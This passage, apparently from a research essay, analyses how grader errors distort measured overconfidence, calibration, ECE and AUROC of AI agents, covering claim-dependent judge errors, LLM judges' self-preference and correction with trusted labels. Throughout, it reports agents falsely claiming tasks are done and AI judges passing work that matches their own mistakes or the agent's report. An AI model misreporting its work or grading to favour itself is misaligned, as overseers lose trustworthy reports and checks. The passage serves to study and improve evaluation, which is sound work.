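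Errors on that scale seem unlikely. OpenAI's engineers judged about 34% of the benchmark's tasks to be broken. If the tests failed every good patch on those tasks and no good patch elsewhere, and good patches were equally common in both groups, the sensitivity would be 0.66. If the tests also passed no bad patches, GPT's true success rate would be about 53% and its gap about 20 points. Tests that pass bad patches would instead make the true gap larger than the measured one. With perfect sensitivity and a specificity of 0.74, the upper limit that Yao and colleagues' figures suggest for a mix of coding benchmarks, a pass rate of 35% would mean that only 12% of the patches were good, and the gap would be 61 points. The direction of the gap is therefore probably right, but its size is very uncertain.

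Grader errors also distort comparisons between agents. If s and t are the same for two agents, the difference between their pass rates is J times the difference between their success rates, where J = s + t − 1 is the grader's Youden index. The agent that succeeds more often still has the higher pass rate. Schultzberg (2026), in *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?*, shows that when comparing two versions of a product, a judge that is equally accurate on both only rescales the difference.

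However, the order of the gaps can change, because the errors shrink differences in measured success but don't change differences in stated probability. Suppose the grader has s = 0.9 and t = 0.8. One agent succeeds on 40% of tasks and states 62% on average, and another succeeds on 60% and states 80%. The first agent is more overconfident, with a gap of 22 points compared with 20 for the second. But the grader passes 48% of the first agent's work and 62% of the second's, so the measured gaps are 14 and 18 points, and the second agent looks more overconfident.

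These results about the average gap hold even if the grader's errors depend on the agent's claims, because s and t can be averages over all of an agent's tasks. The results for the calibration curve, ECE and AUROC do require the errors to be unrelated to the claims.

### The calibration curve

Let m(z) be the agent's true success rate on the tasks where it states probability z. The pass-rate formula applies to those tasks just as it does to the whole benchmark, so the grader passes this share of them:

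graded rate at z = s × m(z) + (1 − t) × (1 − m(z)) = (1 − t) + J × m(z)

Hanada and Futami use the same relationship for people who make errors when labeling data. It keeps the whole calibration curve between 1 − t and s. With s = 0.9 and t = 0.8, the graded rate is 0.9 on tasks where the agent always succeeds and 0.2 on tasks where it always fails.

For a perfectly calibrated agent, m(z) = z. This is how such an agent appears to the grader with s = 0.9 and t = 0.8:

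| Stated probability (and true success rate) | Share the grader passes | How the agent appears |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.27 | underconfident by 0.17 |
| 0.30 | 0.41 | underconfident by 0.11 |
| 0.50 | 0.55 | underconfident by 0.05 |
| 0.67 | 0.67 | calibrated |
| 0.90 | 0.83 | overconfident by 0.07 |
| 1.00 | 0.90 | overconfident by 0.10 |

The measured curve crosses the diagonal at z = (1 − t) / (2 − s − t), which is 0.67 here. This matches the threshold Lee and colleagues derive, because the tasks with a stated probability of z behave like a small benchmark with a success rate of z. A perfectly calibrated agent looks overconfident above the crossing point and underconfident below it. An evaluator seeing this curve would probably conclude that the agent's probabilities were too extreme.

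Where the crossing falls depends on which error is more common. If the grader fails good work as often as it passes bad work (s = t), the crossing is at 0.5. If its only error is failing good work, the crossing is at zero, and a calibrated agent looks overconfident at every level above zero. The crossing is at 1 if the grader's only error is passing bad work, and the agent then looks underconfident at every level below 1.

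A perfectly calibrated agent therefore gets a positive ECE from an imperfect grader, equal to (1 − J) times the average distance between its stated probabilities and the crossing point. With the grader in the table and stated probabilities spread evenly from 0 to 1, the measured ECE is 0.083.

If an agent isn't calibrated, the errors can also lower its measured ECE. Suppose an agent states 0.41 on every task and succeeds on 30% of them. Its true ECE is 0.11, but the grader in the table passes 41% of its work, so its measured ECE is zero. Errors lower the measured ECE when they move the graded rates towards the stated probabilities, and raise it when they move the rates away. A low measured ECE is therefore poor evidence of calibration unless we know roughly how accurate the grader is.

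### Agents tuned to match the grades

Developers often adjust an agent's stated probabilities until they match the observed results. If those results are imperfect grades, the adjustment makes the agent miscalibrated against the truth. With the same grader, an agent tuned perfectly to the grades says 0.83 when its true chance of success is 0.9, and 0.41 when its true chance is 0.3. It is underconfident when its true chance is above 0.67 and overconfident when it is below, the reverse of how a calibrated agent appears when this grader scores it.

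If the true chances are spread evenly from 0 to 1, the tuned agent has a measured ECE of zero and a true ECE of 0.083. A perfectly calibrated agent has a measured ECE of 0.083 and a true ECE of zero. An evaluator who chose the agent with the lower measured ECE would therefore pick the one that is less well calibrated.

Hanada and Futami tested this on four tabular datasets, on subjects such as income and credit default. They trained several kinds of classifier on the original labels, then simulated two to four annotators who flipped labels at fixed rates that depended only on the true class, which made the errors claim-independent by construction. They recalibrated each classifier to the average of the annotators' labels and checked the result against the original labels. Recalibration increased the true ECE in eleven of twelve comparisons, which covered three recalibration methods on each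 dataset. On the income data, for example, Platt scaling, the method Kaddour and colleagues used, raised it from 0.066 to 0.123. In the remaining comparison, it fell negligibly, from 0.107 to 0.106.

Hanada and Futami found the same pattern with real human errors in photographs that annotators had sorted into categories, which the researchers reduced to animals and vehicles. Recalibrating to the annotators' average answers cut the ECE measured against those answers from 0.028 to 0.005 but raised the ECE measured against the dataset's reference labels. The annotators' errors may have depended on the image, so this case is less clean than the simulation.

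Training on wrong labels can have a similar effect. In *How many LLM-labelled rows does a decision encoder need*, Khan and Misri (2026) studied a small model that reads a message and chooses among named options, such as which department should handle a support ticket. They replaced some of the 2,818 training labels with other options chosen at random, retrained the model, and tested it on 1,065 items with unchanged labels.

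| Training labels replaced | Accuracy | Average confidence minus accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.9% | +6.6 points | 0.070 |
| 10% | 86.7% | −4.6 points | 0.064 |
| 20% | 83.5% | −12.3 points | 0.131 |
| 40% | 78.1% | −24.3 points | 0.244 |

The model went from overconfident to underconfident, as the formula predicts for a model that is usually right. If the model in the 20% run had matched its corrupted labels exactly, its average confidence would have been roughly 68%, about 15 points below its accuracy. The observed gap was 12 points. At 10%, the model's bias switched direction but the ECE barely changed, because ECE ignores the sign of an error. Each row with replaced labels comes from a single training run. The trainer also used some of the corrupted labels to make a final adjustment to the model's confidence, so Khan and Misri can't separate the effect of that adjustment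 from the effect of the training itself.

An underconfident system can be less useful even when it is accurate. *SCOPE* (2026) describes an AI judge that compares pairs of answers and abstains when its confidence is below a threshold. It uses a sample of human preferences to set a threshold that keeps its error rate under a chosen limit. In a test with a 10% limit, the researchers randomly reversed up to 20% of those preferences. The judge's true error rate stayed below the limit and fell, because it abstained more often. With 20% reversed, however, many versions of the judge answered almost nothing. At that level, even a judge that was always right would appear to be wrong 20% of the time, twice the limit.

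### AUROC

Claim-independent errors always pull AUROC towards 0.5, provided that J is positive. To see why, let PPV be the share of the grader's passes that are true successes, and NPV the share of its fails that are true failures. An evaluator who computes AUROC from grades compares a random pass with a random fail. There are three possibilities:

- Both grades are right, with probability PPV × NPV. The pair is a true success and a true failure, and the success has the higher stated probability with a chance equal to the true AUROC.
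- Both grades are wrong, with probability (1 − PPV) × (1 − NPV). The pair is the wrong way round, so the chance is 1 minus the true AUROC.
- One grade is wrong. The pair is two successes or two failures, and the chance is 0.5.

Weighting the three chances by their probabilities and simplifying gives:

measured AUROC − 0.5 = (PPV + NPV − 1) × (true AUROC − 0.5)

Menon, van Rooyen and colleagues (2015), in *Learning from Corrupted Binary Labels via Class-Probability Estimation*, proved this for a broad class of label errors. *The effect of uncertainty in patient classification on diagnostic performance estimations* describes the same effect in medicine, where random errors in the reference standard make a diagnostic test look worse and move its AUROC towards 0.5.

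PPV and NPV depend on how often the agent succeeds as well as on the grader, so the same grader can do very different amounts of damage. These are the results for an agent with a true AUROC of 0.80 and a grader with s = 0.9 and t = 0.8:

| True success rate | PPV | NPV | PPV + NPV − 1 | Measured AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.33 | 0.99 | 0.32 | 0.60 |
| 50% | 0.82 | 0.89 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| 90% | 0.98 | 0.47 | 0.45 | 0.63 |

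On the hardest benchmark, two thirds of the grader's passes are really failures, and an agent that distinguishes its successes from its failures fairly well appears to do so only slightly better than chance. An evaluator who compared AUROCs from an easy and a hard benchmark could mistake a difference in success rates for a difference in self-knowledge. Shrinkage could also explain some of the near-chance AUROCs that Kaddour and colleagues found. If PPV + NPV − 1 were 0.5 for their tests, an agent with a true AUROC of 0.66 would score the 0.58 they reported for GPT.

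*Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models* (Santilli, Goliński and colleagues, 2025) describes AUROC in this case as "noisy but unbiased" in its main text, but its appendix derives the formula above and describes the result as "biased toward 0.5". The AUROC values are biased, as the appendix says, and the main text is right only about rankings. If several confidence measures are tested on the same answers with the same grader, the errors pull all of their AUROCs toward 0.5 by the same factor, so their expected order stays the same.

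Their appendix also labels PPV and NPV as TPR and TNR, which usually mean sensitivity and specificity. A reader who put sensitivity and specificity into the formula would get a factor of 0.7 in every row of the table and greatly underestimate the shrinkage when success is rare.

Grader errors also make it harder to tell which of two AUROCs is higher, because they shrink the difference between them. If the errors halve that difference, an evaluator needs roughly four times as many tasks to detect it.

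Menon and colleagues show that the same is true of yes-or-no claims. The Youden index of the claims, measured against the grades, is the true index multiplied by PPV + NPV − 1, so claims of "done" look less informative than they are. Menon and colleagues also give evidence that few other measures preserve rankings under this kind of error.

In the ten-task example, the grader's errors raised AUROC from 0.58 to 0.75, although the formula predicts a drop to 0.53. The prediction was wrong because the errors were not independent of the agent's claims. The grader wrongly passed a task the agent had rated at 0.9 and wrongly failed one the agent had rated at 0.2, which made the agent's ratings look better.

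### Rare false claims

The distortion can be especially large when an agent rarely makes false claims. Suppose an agent claims success on 1,000 tasks and 50 of the claims (5%) are false. A grader with s = t = 0.9 marks 45 of those 50 tasks as failures, but it also marks 95 of the 950 tasks the agent completed as failures. The measured false-claim rate is therefore 140 in 1,000, or 14%, almost three times the true rate. Only about a third of the 140 claims the grader rejects are false.

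Most of the flags come from good work that the grader failed, so the grader's sensitivity matters much more than its specificity. Raising the specificity to 0.99 would leave the measured rate at about 14%, while raising the sensitivity to 0.99 would lower it to 5.5%. A developer who wants to know how often a reliable agent makes false claims should first check how often the grader rejects good work.

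The errors also make improvement look smaller. If the developer halved the agent's true false-claim rate, from 5% to 2.5%, the measured rate would drop only from 14% to 12%. Even an agent that never made a false claim would have a measured rate of 10%.

Advani's measure, the share of failures that the agent presented as successes, has the same weakness when failures are rare. Suppose an agent completes 80% of its tasks, and claims success on 95% of the tasks it completes and 30% of those it fails. With s = t = 0.9, about 31% of the tasks that the grader marks as failures were actually completed, and the agent correctly claimed success on 95% of these. This raises the measured share to 50%, when the true share is 30%.

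### More tasks and more graders

Adding tasks reduces random error but not the bias, because none of these formulas contains the number of tasks. As Schultzberg notes, more tasks only make the biased estimate more precise. Suppose an agent succeeds on 30% of tasks and the grader, with s = 0.9 and t = 0.8, passes 41% on average. With 100 tasks, the 95% margin of error is about 10 points, and the interval around the pass rate would include the true 30% a little more than a third of the time. With 10,000 tasks, the grader still passes 41% on average but the margin is 1 point, so the interval would almost never include 30%. To remove the bias, an evaluator has to estimate s and t, usually from a sample of trusted labels, and reverse the formulas.

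Adding graders can reduce the bias if the evaluator takes a majority vote, but not if the evaluator averages their verdicts. If three graders each have s = 0.9 and t = 0.8, the average of their verdicts has the same expected value as a single verdict, and so the same bias. A majority vote acts as a new grader with its own error rates. If the three graders err independently, the majority has a sensitivity of 0.97 and a specificity of 0.90, and it passes 36% of the agent's work instead of 41%. Hanada and Futami prove that a fixed rule of this kind for combining verdicts removes the bias in general only if the combined verdict is never wrong.

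In one of their simulations, three annotators with independent errors wrongly accepted 8% to 18% of negative examples and wrongly rejected 6% to 16% of positive ones. A majority vote reduced these rates to about 4% and 3%. In one test with a miscalibrated classifier, majority voting estimated the ECE almost as well as a method that corrected for the annotators' error rates. In another test, the correction had a clearer advantage in larger samples, where less random error masked the bias that remained with majority voting.

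A majority vote reduces both kinds of error only if each grader is right more than half of the time on good work and also on bad work. A very lenient grader fails this condition even if most of its verdicts are right. A vote among three such graders, each with s = 0.95 and t = 0.4, raises the sensitivity to 0.99 but lowers the specificity to 0.35.

The graders' errors must also be largely independent of one another. Rerunning a fixed test suite on the same patch normally gives the same verdict, so it adds no information. Asking the same AI judge several times adds very little, as Yang, Hou and Yang (2026) found in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*. They repeatedly asked AI judges to choose the better of two answers in 419 difficult comparisons and measured how strongly each judge's errors were correlated across samples. The correlation was 0.94 to 0.97 for Qwen3 judges and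 0.66 to 0.71 for MiniMax judges. For the smallest Qwen3 judge, going from one vote to five raised accuracy only from 46.3% to 48.2%.

They also tested a formula that predicts a jury's accuracy from the accuracy of one vote and the correlation between votes. Its predictions were typically within one percentage point of the observed accuracy, while predictions that assumed independent errors were typically off by eight or nine points. According to this formula, if one vote is right 85% of the time and the correlation is 0.7, a jury of three is right 85.5% of the time, compared with 94% if the errors were independent.

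Yang, Hou and Yang found that even juries of different models did worse than they would have if the judges' errors were independent. All the judges in a jury received the same prompt, and some answers may lead different models to make the same mistake.

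## What changes when the grader's errors follow the agent's claims?

Grader errors are claim-dependent when, among tasks with the same true outcome, the grader's error rate varies with the agent's confidence. For example, an AI judge might pass many of the failed tasks that the agent called finished but reject nearly all of those the agent admitted failing. Epidemiologists call this differential misclassification. Claim-independent errors bias a comparison towards zero, but claim-dependent errors can bias it in either direction, as Li (2026) notes in *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents*.

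A judge's errors can correlate with an agent's confidence for several reasons. The judge and the agent may both respond to the same surface feature of the work, such as its length or fluency. The judge may read the agent's own report before grading. The two may also share a model family or training data, and so make the same mistakes.

### Two judges with the same error rates

Suppose an agent attempts 1,000 tasks and claims success on 900. It truly succeeded on 580 of those 900 and on 20 of the other 100. Two judges grade every task, each with a sensitivity of 0.95 and a specificity of 0.6, so each passes 570 of the 600 successes and 160 of the 400 failures. The claim-blind judge errs at the same rates whether or not the agent claimed success. The claim-following judge passes failed tasks only where the agent claimed success, so all 160 of its wrong passes are among the 900 claimed tasks.

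| | Truth | Claim-blind judge | Claim-following judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success or pass rate, all tasks | 60% | 73% | 73% |
| Success or pass rate, claimed tasks | 64% | 75% | 79% |
| Success or pass rate, unclaimed tasks | 20% | 51% | 19% |
| Share claimed minus success or pass rate | +30 points | +17 points | +17 points |
| False-claim rate | 36% | 25% | 21% |
| AUROC of the claims | 0.58 | 0.56 | 0.64 |

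Both judges make the agent look less overconfident than it is, and by the same amount, because the average gap depends only on how many errors there are of each kind. But they distort the agent's apparent ability to tell its successes from its failures in opposite directions. The true success rate is 44 points higher on claimed tasks than on unclaimed ones, while the measured difference is 24 points with the claim-blind judge and 60 with the claim-following judge. An evaluator who knew only each judge's sensitivity and specificity would have no reason to prefer either one.

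A judge's errors can also go against the agent's claims. A third judge with the same sensitivity and specificity might pass all 80 unclaimed failures but only 80 of the claimed ones. It would then pass 70% of claimed tasks and 99% of unclaimed tasks, so claiming success would appear to predict failure.

The same thing happens to the calibration curve. If sensitivity and specificity vary with the stated probability z, the share of tasks the grader passes at z is:

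graded rate at z = (1 − t(z)) + (s(z) + t(z) − 1) × m(z)

As before, m(z) is the true success rate at z. If the judge's errors did not depend on the claims, its pass rate would stay between 1 − t and s at every z, here between 0.40 and 0.95. The claim-following judge passes 19% of unclaimed tasks, which is below that range, so an evaluator who knew its overall error rates could tell that its errors depended on the claims. Milder dependence would keep the pass rates within the range, and this check would not detect it.

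In the extreme case, the judge copies the claim, passing every task the agent says it finished and failing the rest. Any agent then looks perfect, with no gap, no false claims and an AUROC of 1. The judge's accuracy equals the accuracy of the agent's claims. In the example, that is only 66%, which a modest check would reveal. But if the claims were right 95% of the time, the judge would also be right 95% of the time, and it would still hide every false claim.

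### When length affects both confidence and grades

Santilli and colleagues studied a shared cause that does not depend on the judge reading a claim. They had four language models answer questions from four datasets and measured the models' confidence with eight methods. They graded the answers with seven graders, ranging from formulas that count overlapping words to AI judges, and also collected four human verdicts on each of 450 answers.

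One common measure of confidence multiplies the probabilities the model gave to each token, or piece of a word, in its answer. Each probability is below 1, so a longer answer tends to get a lower score even if it is correct. Some graders also penalise length. ROUGE-L F1 scores an answer by the longest sequence of words it shares with the reference answer, relative to the lengths of both. If the reference is "Paris", the answer "Paris" scores 1, but "The capital of France is Paris" scores only 0.29. Several studies count an answer as correct only if it scores at least 0.5, so the full sentence would fail.

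Such a grader wrongly fails long correct answers, and the confidence measure gives those same answers low scores. The measure then gets credit for predicting the grader's mistakes. To show how strong this effect is, Santilli and colleagues also used answer length as a confidence measure. Length did about as well as some of the real measures with graders based on word overlap or text similarity, but it came last with AI judges.

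The AI judges also agreed best with people, and Santilli and colleagues recommend using them where possible. But all 450 answers in the human check came from Qwen2.5-7B, and the AI judge that followed written instructions was Qwen2.5-72B, a larger model from the same family. So the check can't show whether that judge grades answers from its own family differently from other answers. Santilli and colleagues warn that using one model both to grade answers and to measure confidence could inflate the results. They also suggest that when a model states its confidence in words, vocabulary or writing style could affect both the confidence and the grade.

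Santilli and colleagues give a general argument in their appendix, again comparing a random pass with a random fail. If the grader tends to wrongly pass work when confidence is high and wrongly fail it when confidence is low, the pass becomes more likely to have the higher confidence, whether or not either grade is right. They conclude that the measured AUROC will then be higher than the true one. If the errors follow the opposite pattern, it will be lower.

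The first of these conclusions is too strong, because grader errors also pull AUROC towards 0.5. When the errors follow the agent's claims, the measured AUROC is higher than that pull alone would leave it, but not necessarily higher than the true value. Suppose a judge in the two-judge example wrongly passed 42% of the failures that the agent claimed as successes and 31% of the other failures. Its errors follow the claims, but the measured AUROC is 0.574, slightly below the true 0.583. An AUROC that looks too low therefore doesn't rule out errors that favour the agent.

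### How poor graders reorder measures of confidence

Ilia and Aziz measured the combined effect of both kinds of error in experiments published in October 2026. They tested four models from the Llama and Qwen families on three sets of 100 questions, for twelve combinations of model and question set. A person graded every answer. Ilia and Aziz then ranked seven measures of confidence by AUROC, first with the human grades and then with automated ones. They classed automated judges as good if their F1 was above 0.7 and poor if it was below 0.3. F1 combines the share of correct answers a judge passes with the share of its passes that are correct.

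The measure that ranked best of seven by the human grades had an average rank between 1.0 and 2.3 with good judges. With poor judges, its average rank was between 4.4 and 6.4 in nine of the twelve combinations, so the best measure often appeared to be among the worst.

Shrinkage alone doesn't change the expected order of the measures, so it could produce this only by bringing the AUROCs so close together that chance determines the ranking. But even if the ranking were completely random, the best measure would finish fourth on average, and in six of the twelve combinations its average rank was worse than fifth.

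The AUROC values themselves give a clearer test. These are averages over the twelve combinations, calculated from the published results:

| | Human grades | Good judges | Poor judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measure ranked best by the human grades | 0.78 | 0.74 | 0.65 |
| Measure ranked worst by the human grades | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0.70 |

Under good judges, the best measure lost a little and the worst barely changed, which shrinkage could fully explain. Shrinkage can't explain the change under poor judges, because it would have lowered the worst measure from 0.58 towards 0.5. That measure instead rose to 0.70 and overtook the best one. In one combination, a measure's AUROC rose from 0.67 by the human grades to 0.96 by the judge's. In another, the best measure's AUROC fell from 0.79 to 0.42, which means higher confidence tended to go with answers the judge marked wrong.

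Individual figures like these are uncertain. If a strict judge passes only ten of 100 answers, the AUROC of a useless measure will typically be about 0.10 away from 0.5 by chance, so the drop to 0.42 might only mean that the judge's grades were close to random. The rise to 0.96 is harder to explain this way unless the judges passed very few answers. Choosing the best and worst measures on the same 100 answers also exaggerates the difference between them. Correcting for this with any new set of grades would shrink the difference but not reverse it.

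In the three combinations where the best measure stayed near the top under poor judges, it was based on the probability the model gave to its answer's wording. In the other nine, the best measure was confidence stated as a number, the probability the model gave to its answer being true, or agreement with other sampled answers. The poor judges included exact matching and word overlap, which also depend on wording. This pattern fits the explanation of Santilli and colleagues, although Ilia and Aziz did not test it.

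Ilia and Aziz also found that judges with similar F1 scores could rank the measures quite differently, even when those scores were between 0.8 and 0.9. On one set of trivia answers, a word-overlap judge seemed to mark more of the model's confident, correct answers as wrong than two AI judges did, although all three had similar F1 scores. Ilia and Aziz therefore recommend checking a judge within the evaluation that will use it, by comparing the rankings it produces with those from human grades.

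### Judges that see the agent's report

Medical researchers distinguish two ways a test's result can influence the verdict used to check it. Incorporation bias arises when the result is one of the criteria for the verdict, as when a panel diagnoses a disease partly from the blood test under study. Review bias arises when the person giving the verdict knows the test result and lets it influence how they interpret other evidence. Both usually make the test look more accurate than it is.

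Agent evaluations can have either problem. Incorporation bias occurs when the grading instructions treat the agent's claim to have finished as evidence of success, because the claim is then part of the grade. Review bias is a risk when the judge is meant to assess only the work but reads a transcript that ends with the agent's report. *Grounded but Not Immune* (Brown, Pahwa and colleagues, 2026) found that even judges able to check the evidence themselves sometimes gave up a correct verdict after seeing an earlier, incorrect one.

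The confidence an answer expresses can also affect its grade. *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024) found that all the judges it tested, including GPT-4o, marked answers down for phrases expressing confidence or doubt, and penalised doubt more. A judge like this will wrongly fail some correct answers because the model admitted it was unsure, which will make the model's expressed confidence look more informative than it is.

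The evidence on agents' reports is mixed. Advani found that AI judges gave customer-service conversations higher completion scores when the agent described actions as completed. Scores were 0.27 to 0.36 higher on a scale from 0 to 1, whatever the true outcome. This is an observed association, and those conversations may also differ in other ways that raise scores.

Li ran a randomised experiment instead. Three AI judges graded 2,100 code patches by 21 coding agents, once with only the patch, once with the agent's final message about it, and once with the same agent's message about a different problem. If the agent's message about the patch misled the judges, they should have passed more of the failed patches after reading it. The share they passed changed by −1.5 percentage points for Gemini 3.5 Flash, −0.5 for GPT-5 mini and +0.6 for GPT-6 Sol. All three changes are compatible with no effect,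 and the 95% intervals rule out increases of more than about 3.5 points.

The two results don't necessarily conflict. A judge of a patch can read the code, while a judge of a conversation has to rely much more on what the agent wrote. Li's result is also an average over all failed patches, so it could hide reports helping the agent on some tasks and hurting it on others. Withholding the report is still a sensible precaution when the work can be graded without it. This isn't possible when the agent's messages are themselves the work being graded, as in customer service, and it doesn't remove other reasons the grader's errors might follow the agent's claims, such as length or shared mistakes.

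### Shared mistakes and favouritism

Different language models often make the same mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared 71 models on about 14,000 multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected by chance. In a comparison of 349 models, those from the same company or with the same basic architecture agreed on wrong answers more often. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that models that got a question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

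Kim and colleagues also used one model as the judge, treating its answers as the answer key for the others. The judge passed wrong answers that matched its own mistakes, which inflated the scores of models less accurate than the judge, especially those from the same company or family.

Mistakes that an agent shares with the judge make the judge's errors claim-dependent if the agent is more confident in those mistakes than in its others. This seems likely when both have learned the same false belief, since the agent would state it confidently and the judge would accept it. After a careless slip, the agent is more likely to be unsure and the judge is more likely to notice. If the judge were equally lenient towards all of the agent's failures, it would have a lower specificity for that agent, but the results for claim-independent errors would still apply.

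Most of these studies did not record how confident the models were. The closest evidence comes from forecasting, where a model's answer is a probability. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found an average correlation of 0.77, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters. The models tended to be wrong on the same questions, in the same direction and by similar amounts. A judge whose errors matched an agent's this closely would often confirm the agent's most confident mistakes.

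Many judges also favour their own answers. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), every judge ranked its own answer to medical questions higher than the other judges ranked it. This was true even of a Qwen model whose answers came first in fewer than 1% of all judgements. Hiding which model had written each answer removed only about 8% of the bias, so seeing their own names can't be the main reason judges favour their own answers.

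A possible cause is that judges prefer text they find predictable. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) cites earlier research that connects self-preference with perplexity, a measure of how unexpected a text is to a model. This could also link the judge's errors to the agent's confidence. If the agent and the judge are similar models, the wording that makes the agent confident in its answer may also make the judge approve of it.

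Favouritism is not universal. *Play Favorites* (2025) found it in GPT models and Claude 3.5 Sonnet but hardly at all in older Claude models. Llama 3 8B was biased against its own answers, and neither Llama nor Mistral models favoured other models in their family. In Li's reanalysis of web-agent runs, a Claude judge passed a Claude agent's failures 5.7 points more often than other agents' failures on the same tasks, but a Llama judge passed a Llama agent's failures 7.9 points less often. Most other same-family comparisons showed no clear difference.

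Some apparent favouritism may only reflect the difficulty of the question, because a model that answered wrongly may also be unable to recognise a better answer. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, tested this by replacing the judge's own wrong answer with an equally wrong answer from another model. The judges often still preferred the wrong answer. On average, judges' uncertainty on hard questions accounted for 89.6% of the self-preference measured in earlier experiments.

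A wrong pass harms the measurement whether it comes from favouritism or confusion, but the cause matters when choosing a judge. A judge from another family would avoid the favouritism, but hard questions could confuse it just as much. Confusion might even make an agent look less discerning than it is. If the agent knows which questions are hard and states low confidence on them, the judge's wrong passes will fall mostly among low-confidence answers.

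### Do stronger judges solve the problem?

A more accurate judge makes fewer errors that can follow the agent's claims. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) found in *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* that models that solved more problems were also better at judging answers, with correlations of 0.71 to 0.90 on tests of maths, factual knowledge and code. Strong models preferred their own answers more often than weak ones did, but mostly because those answers were right. When the largest Qwen model chose between its own answer and another on maths problems where only one was correct, its own answer was correct about 97% of the times it chose it.

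The errors that remain are more worrying. When that model's own answer was wrong and the other was right, it still chose its own 86% of the time on maths and 73% on factual questions. Stronger models in the study generally did this more often. This may be partly because strong models only get hard questions wrong, and those are also difficult to judge.

The control that Roytburg and colleagues devised helps to separate these explanations. On a set of open-ended requests, they compared how often Qwen2.5 models of different sizes voted for their own inferior answers and for similarly inferior answers by others:

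| Size of the judge (billions of parameters) | Votes for its own inferior answer | Excess over votes for others' inferior answers |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 49.8% | −0.2 points |
| 1.5 | 48.7% | −0.4 points |
| 3 | 41.4% | −2.3 points |
| 7 | 37.6% | +4.9 points |
| 14 | 24.9% | +9.2 points |
| 32 | 22.3% | +11.9 points |

The larger judges made this mistake much less often, but a larger share of the mistakes they did make came from genuine self-preference. For the largest judge, the share was more than half. This trend may not hold in general, because the study tested one family of models on one dataset and relied on a panel of other AI models to decide which answers were inferior.

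Kim and colleagues similarly found that more accurate models agreed more often when they were wrong, even if they came from different companies. Replacing both the agent and the judge with better models could therefore lead to fewer wrong passes but make the remaining ones more likely to match the agent's mistakes.

Asking judges to reason at length before giving a verdict may make them less likely to favour their own wrong answers. Chen and colleagues found this effect, but Roytburg and colleagues found little evidence of it once they controlled for question difficulty.

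Recent judges still make many errors. Li asked three of them to grade patches from 35 versions of a coding agent. For the typical version, GPT-6 Sol passed 40% of the patches that had failed the tests, while GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3.5 Flash passed about 66%. Some of those patches may have been correct, and the judges could not run the code. GPT-6 Sol was the strictest, but its specificity of about 0.6 is no better than that of the two judges in the invented example.

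In a different test, GPT-6 Sol also ranked two customer-service agents in the wrong order. Based on the final state of the shop's database, the success rate of an agent built on GPT-4o was 9 points lower than that of one built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but GPT-6 Sol rated it almost 18 points higher. GPT-6 Sol had often failed the Claude agent for breaking a procedural rule that the database check ignores. These errors followed one agent's habits, which is not the same as following its claims, but they show that a capable judge's errors can have a strong pattern.

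The pattern of a judge's errors matters unless the judge is very accurate. If we raise both sensitivity and specificity to 0.95 in the example with 1,000 tasks, the judge makes only 50 errors. If those errors follow the claims as closely as possible, the judge passes none of the 100 unclaimed tasks, although 20 of them succeeded, and the agent's AUROC appears to be 0.62 instead of 0.58. The claim-following judge, with 190 errors, gave 0.64. Because the agent rarely admits failure, a few errors have a large effect and are hard to find. A random sample of 100 tasks would include about ten that the agent did not claim, and only about two of those would be successes.

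## How can the gap be corrected with a sample of trusted labels?

Experts can rarely check every task, but they can label a sample, which lets evaluators estimate how often the grader errs. Some evaluators use these trusted labels to estimate the grader's sensitivity and specificity, then solve the pass-rate formula for the true success rate. Others measure how far the grader's pass rate exceeds the experts' on the labelled tasks and subtract that difference from the grader's pass rate on the whole benchmark. The two methods can give quite different answers from the same labels, because solving the formula magnifies chance differences when the grader is weak.

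### Solving for the true success rate

The pass rate equals (1 − t) + J × θ, where θ is the true success rate and J = s + t − 1. If we know s and t, we can solve for θ:

θ = (pass rate + t − 1) / (s + t − 1)

Lee and colleagues credit this estimator to Rogan and Gladen, who published it in 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. For the grader in the ten-task example (s = 0.6, t = 0.8), a pass rate of 40% gives a corrected estimate of 0.2 / 0.4 = 0.5. This equals the true success rate, so the correction brings the gap from +0.30 to its true value of +0.20.

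*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used the estimator to correct the results of an AI judge that decided whether two reviewers had made similar criticisms. The judge had a sensitivity of 87.1% and a specificity of 96.8%. At these values, correction lowers a raw similarity rate of 5% to about 2% but leaves a raw rate of 20% unchanged, because the judge's false positives and false negatives cancel at that rate. The published corrections were likewise largest for pairs that included a human reviewer, where the raw rate was 5% to 8%, and below one percentage point for pairs of AI reviewers, where it was about 20%.

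The formula also works separately for each level of stated probability if the grader's errors are claim-independent. Otherwise, it can remove the error in the average gap but make the calibration curve worse, as it does for one of the two judges in the 1,000-task example. Both judges have s = 0.95 and t = 0.6 and pass 73% of all tasks, so the formula gives the correct overall success rate of 60% for each. For the claim-blind judge, it also recovers the true rates of 64% on claimed tasks and 20% on unclaimed ones. For the claim-following judge, it gives 71% on claimed tasks and −38% on unclaimed ones.

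### The corrected label and noise-corrected ECE

Hanada and Futami apply the same correction to individual tasks. They replace each grade G with a corrected label:

U = (G − (1 − t)) / J

With s = 0.9 and t = 0.8, a pass becomes 1.14 and a fail becomes −0.29. Neither value makes sense as a verdict on one task, but the corrected labels are right on average. The grader passes 90% of true successes, so their corrected labels average 1. It passes 20% of true failures, so their corrected labels average 0.

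To estimate ECE, Hanada and Futami sort the tasks into bins by stated probability and compare the corrected labels with the claims:

noise-corrected ECE = sum over bins of (share of tasks in the bin) × |average U − average Z|

In the earlier example, an agent stated 0.41 confidence on every task and succeeded on 30% of them. Its measured ECE was zero because the grader passed 41% of its work. The corrected labels average (0.41 − 0.2) / 0.7 = 0.30, which gives the true ECE of 0.41 − 0.30 = 0.11.

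Hanada and Futami prove a limit on the estimate's error that adds up three parts:

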